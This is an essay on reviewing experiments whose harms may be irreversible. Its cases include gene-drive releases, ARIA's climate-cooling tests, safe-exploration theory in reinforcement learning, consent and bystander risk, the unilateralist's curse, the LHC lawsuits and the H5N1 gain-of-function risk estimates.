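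In 2017 the European agency revised its guideline to cover repeated doses as well as single ones. The agency asks companies to set a maximum dose and stopping rules in advance. Dosing should stop if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two in the same group have severe reactions of a less dangerous kind. With these rules, researchers don't have to argue about causes while dosing continues.

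### Gene drives and the first open release

A gene drive passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, while an ordinary gene variant passes to about half. In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms into the environment, but they backed laboratory work and highly controlled field trials. They recommended a phased pathway from preparation and laboratory research to field-based research, staged environmental release and post-release surveillance. Researchers would move to the next phase only after meeting its conditions.

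The pathway protects people well while the animals stay in cages, but that protection ends at the first open release of a drive that can spread by itself, even if the researchers call it a small field trial. A simple model shows why, assuming that animals mate at random, carriers are as healthy as the rest, and every carrier passes the drive to all its offspring. An unmodified copy of the gene can then come only from a parent with two unmodified copies. If a share *p* of all copies is unmodified in one generation, the share in the next is *p*².

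If 1% of copies are modified at the start, *p* = 0.99, and after nine generations the unmodified share is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. A release one-tenth the size needs only about three more generations to reach the same point, perhaps two or three months for a malaria mosquito. Real drives spread less efficiently, because resistance evolves and carriers may be weaker, but in the model a smaller release offers little protection.

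Researchers can add an intermediate stage by splitting the gene drive into parts that separate over the generations, so that it spreads for a while and then fades. This is much safer than releasing the full version, though it can't show how far the full version would spread.

Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes, began with mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved the release in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the villages concerned also gave their approval. On 11 August, the group released about 16,000 males modified to produce almost only male offspring, according to Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*.

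A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The research ministry halted all work and said the remaining samples would be destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. Officials also used insecticide against the released males, according to GeneConvene's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research*. They could reasonably expect this to work, because any survivors carried a change that would die out. With a self-spreading drive, they would have had to find every carrier before it bred. Staging kept the release reversible, even though officials reversed it for a reason that was not one of the project's own stopping rules.

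The setback also affected other countries. In Uganda, Target Malaria's team lost the chance to build on their colleagues' data. Jonathan Kayondo, who leads the team, had not expected the decision because those colleagues had all their approvals. By August 2026 the Ugandan team was working with strains that carry no gene drive and had no releases planned, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*.

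Interest has continued elsewhere. allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) reports that Tanzanian researchers at a June 2026 conference called gene-drive mosquitoes a promising tool. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* says a planned study of modified mosquitoes there should inform larger studies.

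### Reversibility as a condition of funding

ARIA applies a stricter rule to its outdoor climate-cooling experiments. Under its *Programme oversight + governance*, the agency will consider funding an outdoor test only if it releases no toxic material and its effects either disappear within 24 hours or are fully reversible. Independent experts then assess the environmental and legal risks, and an oversight committee reviews the plan. Only five of the programme's 22 projects include outdoor experiments, which address questions that models and indoor work can't answer.

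ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* describes how the teams intend to comply. To study how mineral dusts change in the stratosphere, one team will send up a few milligrams in a closed container on a glider and bring them all back to the laboratory. Another team will spray seawater for five to ten minutes at a time and watch it drift out to sea. The team may look for an effect on clouds only if this proves safe, and the British tests will not start before 2028. Monitors must halt any experiment that has "unexpected impacts". This stopping rule is rather loose, because it leaves people to decide during the experiment what they should have expected.

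The first test under the programme began in Nunavut, northern Canada, in January 2026. Researchers pump seawater onto the Arctic ice in winter, where it freezes and thickens the ice. They start with 0.1 square kilometres and may later cover up to 1 square kilometre. They want the extra ice to slow melting in summer, so the test's effects will last much longer than 24 hours, and the test has to qualify as fully reversible instead.

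ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval with conditions, but warned that the test could be a first step towards larger-scale intervention. It noted that one of the organizations involved exists to "prove and scale new methods" of preserving sea ice. ARIA's chief executive approved the funding nine days later, with conditions about legal checks and local consent.

ARIA's rule is good because a reviewer can apply it before the experiment begins and the applicant has to show that the effects will end. But it covers only the physical effects. If the ice test succeeds, nobody can take back the knowledge, and someone under looser rules may use it. The rule also excludes any experiment large or long enough to reveal effects on regional rainfall, which are among the main worries about cooling the climate.

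### Can an agent learn safely without knowing what is dangerous?

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, observes what happens and receives a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. It has to explore to find out which actions earn high rewards. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake.

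Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They considered agents guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. "Optimal" here means that the agent's prospects approach the best available from its present position. This is a weak requirement, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as is possible there. Yet they proved that such an agent almost certainly ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

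1. Suppose that the agent tries some course of action five times and then gives it up for good.
2. There is a possible world that fits everything the agent has seen, but in which the sixth try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent with a guarantee for every world can't ignore that one, so it must try again. The same holds after any number of tries, so it never stops trying anything that it keeps having the chance to do.
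4. If one of those things has at least some fixed probability of destroying the agent each time, the risk accumulates, as it does over repeated runs of a dangerous experiment, and the agent's chance of surviving shrinks towards zero.

The agent can escape this only if it stops getting opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". They argue that people or autopilots with no way to destroy themselves would have lost most of their ordinary abilities.

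The proof assumes that the agent runs forever and can't rule out any computable world in advance. It also assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could sensibly stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption, and add that the result holds even without it for the existing agents with this guarantee.

The theorem is an argument against promising to become optimal whatever the world is like, not against all exploration. An agent that maximizes its expected reward, given what it believes, may decide that another experiment isn't worth the risk. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it. A research programme likewise has to leave some questions unanswered if there is no safer way to answer them.

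*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from an even simpler problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing shows which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, so in the paper the agent can ask a mentor for help.

The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues compares its situation with earlier ones in which it asked a mentor for help. If the mentor chose the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks, and takes the action the mentor chooses. Plaut and colleagues proved that over a long enough run, the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero, as does the share of steps on which the agent asks. Cohen and colleagues had earlier designed an agent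 that also leaves exploration to a mentor. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee counts the damage done along the way, while Cohen and colleagues' concerns how well the agent eventually does from wherever it has ended up.

The result depends on some demanding assumptions:

- The mentor is always available and answers before the agent acts.
- An action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.
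- The agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar.
- The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class of rules simple enough to learn.

The agent may also have to ask questions very often. In the part of the proof on avoiding catastrophe, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one measurement and more than 500,000 with ten.

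These assumptions are reasonable for a surgical robot with an experienced surgeon standing by. They fit a new kind of experiment badly, because no one has the experience to say which steps are safe. A cautious mentor could still refuse every unfamiliar step. The agent would then be as safe as the mentor and match the mentor's results, which is all the theorem guarantees, but it would learn nothing about the steps they both avoided.

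### When a small trial does not predict a large one

Even a well-staged programme assumes that the results of each trial help predict the results of the next, and they may not. In Rennes, doses of up to 20 milligrams a day were harmless, but 50 milligrams a day was catastrophic. Researchers can learn how long modified male mosquitoes survive by releasing some without a gene drive, but they can't learn this way how a drive would spread through a region.

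The problem may be worst for cooling the climate. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can fully test stratospheric particles without deploying them at full scale. The weather varies so much that it would hide the effect of a small release. Particles added to an existing cloud of particles also grow larger than those released into clean air, which changes how well they reflect sunlight. Pare reported in *First experiment to thicken Arctic ice with seawater shows promise* (2026) that the first scientific field test of thickening sea ice was promising, but that whether the method would work on a large scale remains a big question.

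A reviewer can't remove this weakness but can make it easier to notice. The applicant should say what will change between stages besides size, such as how long the exposure lasts or whether the thing under test can reproduce, and should predict the result of each stage in writing. If the result differs from the prediction, the researchers should stop until they can explain it, even if no harm was done, because they have misunderstood something that may matter more at the next stage. TeGenero's monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, which the review of TGN1412 says should have prompted more caution, but they did not fall seriously ill and the company went on to human volunteers.

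## Find out who is exposed, whether they agree and who may decide

Even a well-designed trial leaves some risk, so a reviewer has to find out who is exposed to it, whether they have agreed and, if they can't agree, who may decide for them. The men who received TGN1412 had at least volunteered, but most of the people whom an escaped virus or a mirror bacterium could harm would never have heard of the experiment.

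### Rules for people who can leave

Modern research ethics owes much to the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. In 1947 the American judges listed ten rules for acceptable experiments, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Under point 9, subjects may end the experiment if continuing seems impossible to them. Under point 10, the scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage if continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill a subject.

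A US national commission published the Belmont Report in 1979, setting out three principles (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). Respect for persons requires informed consent and the freedom to withdraw at any time. Beneficence requires researchers to reduce harm and weigh it against benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. One of the commission's examples was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men without effective treatment for syphilis to watch the disease progress.

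The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. It includes participants' right to withdraw without reprisal. If the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, researchers must consider whether to continue, change or immediately stop the study. Under the current version, researchers should also involve participants' communities and avoid or minimize harm to the environment.

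These rules assume that somebody can end the experiment. Someone who walks out of a psychology study is usually no longer exposed to its risks. The men in London could refuse further tests, but the drug was already in their blood. Nobody could withdraw from the release of a self-copying organism, because it could spread to wherever they went. The researcher could not fulfil the duty to stop either, because shutting down the laboratory would not contain what had already escaped.

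A reviewer can apply point 10 by asking the applicant exactly what they would do to end the experiment an hour after it started, and what they would do a month after. If the answer for either time is "nothing", the only protection left is consent at the start, which bystanders have not given.

Point 5 of the Nuremberg Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps," where the physicians are also subjects. A scientist whose experiment could kill everyone is also one of its subjects, but sharing the risk with 8 billion people does not mean they have agreed to it.

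Ethicists already disagree about the right to withdraw in xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue, usually from pigs, into people. A pig virus might adapt to its human host and spread, so some ethicists want recipients to agree to lifelong monitoring and give up the right to withdraw from it. Others reply that if the danger is that great, it may be too soon to do the operation.

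In *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, Denner (2026) argues that the conflict hardly exists. Recipients need lifelong drugs to prevent rejection, so anyone who abandoned medical care would lose the organ and die, and so no longer endanger the public. This is only partly reassuring, because a patient could keep taking the drugs but refuse to give samples for virus research, and a virus might reach other people before the patient died. But Denner is right that US officials wrote their guidance on withdrawal for trials that people can leave without lasting consequences.

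### People outside the study

A bystander is a person at risk from an experiment who is not one of its subjects. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (Steel, 2026) reports that US rules set no specific limit on the risk to bystanders and do not require their consent. The Belmont commission mentioned risks to "society at large" but gave special weight to the subjects' own risks and benefits. It left policy on social experiments to a later body.

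This became a practical problem in 2016, when US scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could have passed it on through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes, and Zika can severely damage the brains of unborn babies. An expert panel led by the bioethicist Seema Shah reviewed the idea for the National Institutes of Health. According to The Hastings Center, the panel found that such a trial might be justifiable in principle but was not at the time, because nobody had shown that it would speed up a vaccine enough. Steel reports that the panel also required researchers to reduce the risk to bystanders to "near-zero", because bystanders generally can't know about the risk, protect themselves from it or consent to it.

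Members of the panel then proposed a new kind of review in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018). Institutional review boards, the committees that approve studies on people, are responsible only for protecting research subjects. For bystanders, "no one is on the hook", Shah said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*.

Under the proposal, funding agencies would keep a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians and patient representatives. They would look for studies that expose bystanders to substantial risks they can't protect themselves from, and for studies whose risks are disputed and whose social benefit depends heavily on circumstances. A small group from the list would then publish an opinion on whether the trial had merit and what precautions it needed. This would be a real improvement, but research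 that a company pays for itself might never go through this review.

Researchers can also reduce the risk directly. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping infected volunteers in strict isolation while they are contagious, which is hard on them. Alternatively, health officials can use genetic tests to look for the trial strain in local infections, though this would only detect an escape, not prevent it.

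As in Kent's calculations for the colliders, any judgement that a risk is "near zero" must account for how many people are exposed. A one-in-a-million chance of death for each of 8.2 billion people means 8,200 expected deaths.

### Can a community consent?

In 1998 the transplant researcher Fritz Bach and his colleagues argued that the public should help decide whether to allow xenotransplantation, because the risk was collective. Sparrow, in *Xenotransplantation, Consent and International Justice*, asked which public they meant. A new infection could cross borders and endanger the lives of people anywhere in the world, and no existing institution could obtain consent from all of them. A few years without apparent harm would not prove xenotransplantation safe, because the most worrying viruses can stay hidden for a long time. Sparrow thinks that performing the transplants may be the only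 way to measure the risk.

In 2001, Canada began consulting its own public about xenotransplantation, as Cheng recounts in *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*. A telephone survey reached 1,519 people, and another 107 attended forums lasting two and a half days, where they could question experts. The organizers reported that most informed Canadians did not support xenotransplantation at that time, and advised against trials.

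James Wright, a xenotransplantation researcher, read the forum votes differently. He added the 46% who had said yes with conditions to the 19% who had said no for now but possibly later, and concluded that about two-thirds supported xenotransplantation as a possible future treatment. Both readings fit the votes, but only the organizers' reading addresses whether to start trials now. Wright also complained that forum participants had not heard about existing draft safety standards. He thought experts should decide whether trials went ahead, while the public could say only whether it might want the treatment one day.

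Getting individual consent from everyone at risk would be even harder. Merlocco and Hurst (2024), in *Challenges in Paediatric Xenotransplantation*, point out that a patient's family and friends have contacts of their own, who have further contacts, so the list of people to ask never ends. They would include family and friends in discussing the risk and giving informed consent, but would not let them veto the patient's decision.

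Surgeons have put pig hearts and kidneys into living patients. In the first pig-heart transplant, in January 2022, screening missed a pig virus that contributed to the patient's death, although Denner reports that the virus does not infect human cells. The *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper on the History, Current Status* acknowledges that these transplants expose the world's population to new risks, including a remote risk of a pandemic, and that nobody has systematically consulted the public about the trials.

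### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel applied research ethics to technology in general in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to know its risks and benefits. Introducing it into society is then itself an experiment. He proposed 16 conditions for doing this responsibly, including democratic approval and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits. Six of the conditions bear directly on irreversibility:

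- People are able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- They scale it up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more.
- They keep the set-up flexible and avoid becoming locked in to the technology.
- The experiment does not weaken society's ability to recover from shocks.
- Subjects can withdraw.
- Any harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, somebody compensates for it.

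Releasing a mirror bacterium would probably violate all six conditions. Other projects would violate only some. Published model weights, for example, can't be recalled, but a developer can still release a weaker model before a stronger one. The list therefore helps identify what is wrong with a proposal, even one that can't meet every condition.

When a new bridge damages somebody's house, compensating the owner is a reasonable substitute for undoing the damage. But compensation requires someone to pay, someone to receive the money and an institution to settle the amount, and a global catastrophe could leave none of these.

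Compensation can also fail when nearly everyone survives. A company worth $10 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for only a thousandth of it. Its owners can lose no more than the $10 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount the insurers could pay.

Researchers could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At $10 million per expected death, roughly the figure US agencies use, a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $10 per person, or $82 billion for the whole world. That cost would discourage frivolous experiments. But people who turned down the $10 would still be at risk, poor people might accept much less because they needed the money, and people not yet born couldn't collect it.

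### Four ways to justify a risk without consent

Steel shows why the strictest view, that everyone may veto risks other people impose on them, can't hold in general. Suppose that driving to work slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor collapses onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour each have a veto, the driver may neither drive to work nor stay at home. The same would happen with xenotransplantation, because bystanders could veto the operations and patients dying for lack of an organ could veto a ban. If a risk affected the whole world, 8.2 billion people would have a veto, and we couldn't find out how people not yet born would use theirs.

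In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also began with a right not to be put at risk, but he allowed exceptions. He argued that people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but the system lets them all travel. This is a better test than adding up everyone's gains and losses, because it doesn't let a large benefit to some people excuse a risk to someone who gets nothing.

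Xenotransplantation seems to fail Hansson's test. Sparrow argues that most poor people will never be able to afford it, although an epidemic would hit them hardest because they have the weakest health services. A dangerous experiment to develop a vaccine might pass if everybody would get the vaccine. The test is harder to apply to future people, who can't impose risks on us in return. They can inherit the benefits of our risk-taking, as we inherited a world without smallpox, but not if the experiment prevents them from being born.

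Another approach is to ask what people would agree to if we could consult them. Martine Rothblatt, an entrepreneur who has written on the ethics of xenotransplantation, suggested taxing each operation $13,000 to pay for basic health care for the billion people who lack it, and giving some of the transplants to poor countries. She argued that with such a package we could presume people's consent.

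Sparrow agrees that people in poor countries might well accept a new risk in exchange for basic health care. But he argues that rich countries already owe them that care, so offering it on those terms would exploit their need. Hypothetical consent is even less reliable for future people, because whoever describes the choice decides what they are imagined to know, and can largely determine the answer that way. They may refuse any extra risk if they assume that they will be born whatever we do, but accept it if they know that the experiment could cure a disease they would otherwise have.

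In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He thought that people may gamble with their own lives, and that a leader may gamble with a nation's future to escape a terrible evil, but not merely to make life better. He considered consent the wrong basis for decisions about humanity's survival. Future people can't consent to never existing, and Jonas denied that we may presume their consent. He based his rule on a duty to ensure that there are people in the future, because he thought that those who do not yet exist have no rights.

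Jonas's rule deals with the unborn more directly than the other approaches do. But a reviewer should apply it only where there is a specific mechanism for disaster, because otherwise it would forbid even harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Like the strong precautionary principle, it gives little help when refusing to allow the research is also dangerous.

Steel prefers democratic authorization. He argues that researchers who obey the laws of a democratic state already have the community's permission, because citizens can change those laws. He doesn't require the state to represent everyone perfectly, since by that standard no real government would have the authority to set taxes or fire-safety rules either. He makes an exception for governments that plainly don't represent the group concerned, such as a persecuted minority.

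This is a practical answer for a trial whose effects stay in one country. Steel acknowledges that the people affected by research may include "nearly every living and future person" and that nobody knows how to consult them all, but he still considers democratic states the best institutions available. Sparrow's objection is strong here: a country's citizens have no more right to risk foreigners' lives than a patient has to risk the neighbours' lives. If a danger could spread everywhere, one government's approval is not enough, and the nearest thing to democratic authorization would be an international agreement. Future people would still have no vote. Wales has had an official who speaks for future generations since 2016, but that official cannot obtain their consent.

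### One optimist in ten

In practice, the decision often belongs to whoever is able to run the experiment. Suppose that ten groups could each carry out a project that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If 30 groups can each go ahead with a project, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even if every group is careful and means well, because the group that acts is the one that most overestimated the project's value.

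"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that groups share their evidence before acting. A group that is alone in wanting to proceed should also take this as a sign that it may be wrong. If the groups still disagree, each should do what they would have decided together, for example by majority vote, even though it has the power to act alone.

Physicists faced this problem in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions, in case it helped Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway that April. Within days, German scientists wrote to their government about the uses of uranium.

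Countries can be in the same position as laboratories. In 1998 the infectious-disease specialist Peter Collignon warned that places with lax rules could become havens for dangerous xenotransplants. Cheng reports that a doctor in Mexico City later implanted pig cells in at least 22 children and teenagers with diabetes. Two of them were Canadian, although no such trial had taken place in Canada. Local authorities eventually stopped the work under pressure from scientists abroad. In 2004 the World Health Assembly, made up of the World Health Organization's member states, urged countries to allow xenotransplants only under effective national control.

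Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If a project is safe and valuable, and each of ten groups has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is also 65%. The table compares four rules for ten reviewers who each make a mistake 10% of the time, independently of one another.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
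|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| At least six must approve | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 610 |
| At least eight must approve | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| All ten must approve | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Requiring eight of the ten reviewers to approve is sensible if a wrong approval would be permanent and a wrong refusal would only cause a delay. Requiring six may be better if people will die during the delay. The very small numbers deserve only limited trust, because real reviewers, like safety arguments, often share assumptions, and none of these rules catches a mistake that all ten make. The vote also has no effect if the laboratory doesn't have to obey it.

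Refusals are sometimes mistaken. Steel describes trials planned in the early 2000s to test whether tenofovir, a drug for people with HIV, could also prevent infection. Activists in Cambodia and Cameroon raised serious concerns, such as who would care for participants who became infected. Rumours also spread, including a false one that the pills contained HIV. The authorities in both countries cancelled the trials. Later studies elsewhere showed that drug combinations containing tenofovir prevent HIV infection very effectively when people take them as directed. Cancelling the trials was a serious mistake, but other researchers could correct it.

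### The collider lawsuits

Someone who believes that a laboratory is about to make a fatal mistake can go to court. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in a federal court in Hawaii, asking it to stop the LHC until after a further safety review. The judge dismissed the case that September. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it, so the American law requiring environmental studies of major federal projects did not apply. The judge acknowledged that the debate concerned people other than physicists, too.

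An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It held that a speculative fear of future harm was not an injury that allows someone to sue. The court added that even if such a fear were enough, the US government did not run the collider, so its failure to write an environmental report would not cause the destruction of the Earth.

European courts were no more willing to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint in 2010 because the woman who brought it had not coherently explained how the experiments could cause the disaster. It held that she had to do so even though she feared the destruction of the Earth.

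The German court's requirement is fair, since otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. The American requirement is more troubling, because the courts may no longer exist by the time the harm stops being speculative. None of these courts heard the scientific evidence and decided for itself whether the collider was safe.

Judges are understandably reluctant to rule on particle physics. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson suggested that they could instead examine how the scientists concluded that the experiment was safe. A judge can ask whether the people who assessed the risk had an interest in the result, whether their earlier safety arguments had failed, and whether anyone had seriously looked for mistakes in the current one. Unless courts start doing this, the last people able to stop a dangerous experiment will usually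 be those who fund or license it.

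## Worked case: making viruses more dangerous in order to study them

Funders have had to decide several times whether to allow experiments on H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections. It very rarely spreads between people. By 2011 virologists had long disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so and cause a pandemic. Two groups funded by the US government set out to learn whether the virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals.

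Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups wanted to find genetic markers of spread among mammals, so that people who monitor bird flu could look for them. Each group needed only a few genetic changes to produce a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that all the changes in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had all of them.

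In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) recounts that Fouchier called the virus he created "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". A US advisory board at first wanted the journals to leave out the methods. It then approved publishing revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers had agreed to stop such work for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* reports that the pause lasted a year.

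The two sides disagreed about how likely an escape was and whether the knowledge was worth the risk. Neither claimed that anyone could reverse a pandemic. No one has ever stopped an easily transmitted flu from spreading globally once it was widespread, and although flu pandemics do end, the deaths they cause can't be undone.

### The claimed benefits

Bird flu has far more strains than anyone can study closely. If monitoring teams know which genetic changes help it spread between mammals, they can focus on the strains with those changes. Experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in the local H5N1. They also used such changes to judge another bird flu, H7N9, an immediate threat.

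Health officials have to choose which strains to prepare vaccines against before they know which one will spread. In *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments*, Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014) argued that the experiments help officials make that choice and prepare for pandemics generally. Many of these researchers worked at the World Health Organization's influenza centres, so they knew the task well.

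Some supporters thought the main benefit was the discovery that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. Before 2011, some flu experts doubted that the virus was a serious pandemic threat, and the only way to prove that it could spread this way was to make a version that did.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby doubted that any of this had made people safer. The same genetic change can have different effects in different strains. The 2009 pandemic flu strain lacked a change that experts treat as a warning sign, and when that change appeared in some later samples, it didn't make the virus more contagious or more severe. Nobody has ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began, so nobody can check whether the markers improve predictions. CDC officials did act on the markers, but their experience doesn't show that they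 chose the right strains.

Some governments were stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no change in policy afterwards. Five years after the experiments were published, Adam, Magee and colleagues concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (2017) that the expected benefits had "yet to materialize".

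The money could also have paid for other ways of fighting flu, such as better vaccines and treatments. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that reviewers should compare these experiments with such alternatives rather than with doing nothing. Research brings benefits nobody can foresee, as supporters often say, but this applies equally to the research that would replace these experiments.

### Up to 1.4 million expected deaths a year

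*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year on a virulent, transmissible flu by multiplying the following factors.

1. **Infections per laboratory-year.** US laboratories handling dangerous organisms reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
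2. **Chance of spread.** Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak that spread worldwide. A more detailed simulation gave about 10% to 20%.
3. **Share of the world infected.** Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of people, and the world then had about 7 billion.
4. **Fatality.** The virus might kill 60% of the people it infected, like confirmed H5N1, or only 1% if it had become much milder.

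The first two factors give a chance of causing a pandemic of

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% to 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

per laboratory-year. The last two give a death toll of

24% × 7 billion × 1% ≈ 17 million to 38% × 7 billion × 60% ≈ 1.6 billion.

Lipsitch and Inglesby printed this range as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, and their final range was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million seems to be a slip, because a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is only 200 expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance of 17 million is about 1,700.

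A second estimate of the first factor used records from the laboratories of one US research institute. They had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3, or about a 1% chance of infection per full-time worker per year. Using this figure raised the result to between 10,000 and over 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons why its result might be too high or too low. Many flu laboratories have better protection than those in the record, and a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which makes infections at level 3 look rarer than they were. The calculation also leaves out theft, sabotage and the possibility that someone else would make the virus from the published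 method.

### Less than once in 33 billion years

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied in January 2015 that these figures did not account for the precautions in his own laboratory. His staff handled the virus through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals and received a vaccine against the same virus. Anyone exposed would take antiviral drugs and go into quarantine.

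He started from the same US record but noted that none of the reported infections involved a virus. That gave him an infection rate below one in 70,000 per person per year. He reduced it tenfold for the cabinets, training and other precautions, then by 65% for the vaccine and by 80% for the drugs. With ten people in the laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

Next he reduced the 5% to 60% chance of spread. A vaccinated, treated worker would shed perhaps a hundredth as much virus. Quarantine would limit the worker's contacts to one person at most, compared with the about 100 people an adult would normally meet in five days. He halved the result because the ferret viruses spread less well than ordinary human flu. His final estimate was less than one spreading infection in 33 billion years.

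The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks this factor down into Fouchier's separate changes and lists the objections Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raise in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*.

| Fouchier's change | Risk falls by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viruses, per person with access | 14 | No infections in a short record does not prove a rate this low |
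| Cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Some allowance is fair, but this number is a guess |
| Vaccine | 3 | Many workers in the accident record already had vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | They help only if someone notices the exposure |
| Less virus shed | 100 | A factor of 5 to 8 is more realistic |
| Quarantine | 100 | It also depends on noticing the exposure |
| Weaker spread than human flu | 2 | This undermines the reason for using ferrets |

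The objection to the first change is that, by the 3/*n* rule, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, not much lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Accidental infections had also occurred in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and Britain.

The drugs and the quarantine can fail together because both depend on someone noticing the infection. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, that worker receives no drugs and goes home as usual. The two precautions then can't reduce the total risk more than tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. Investigators have found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, which suggests that workers often miss the moment of exposure.

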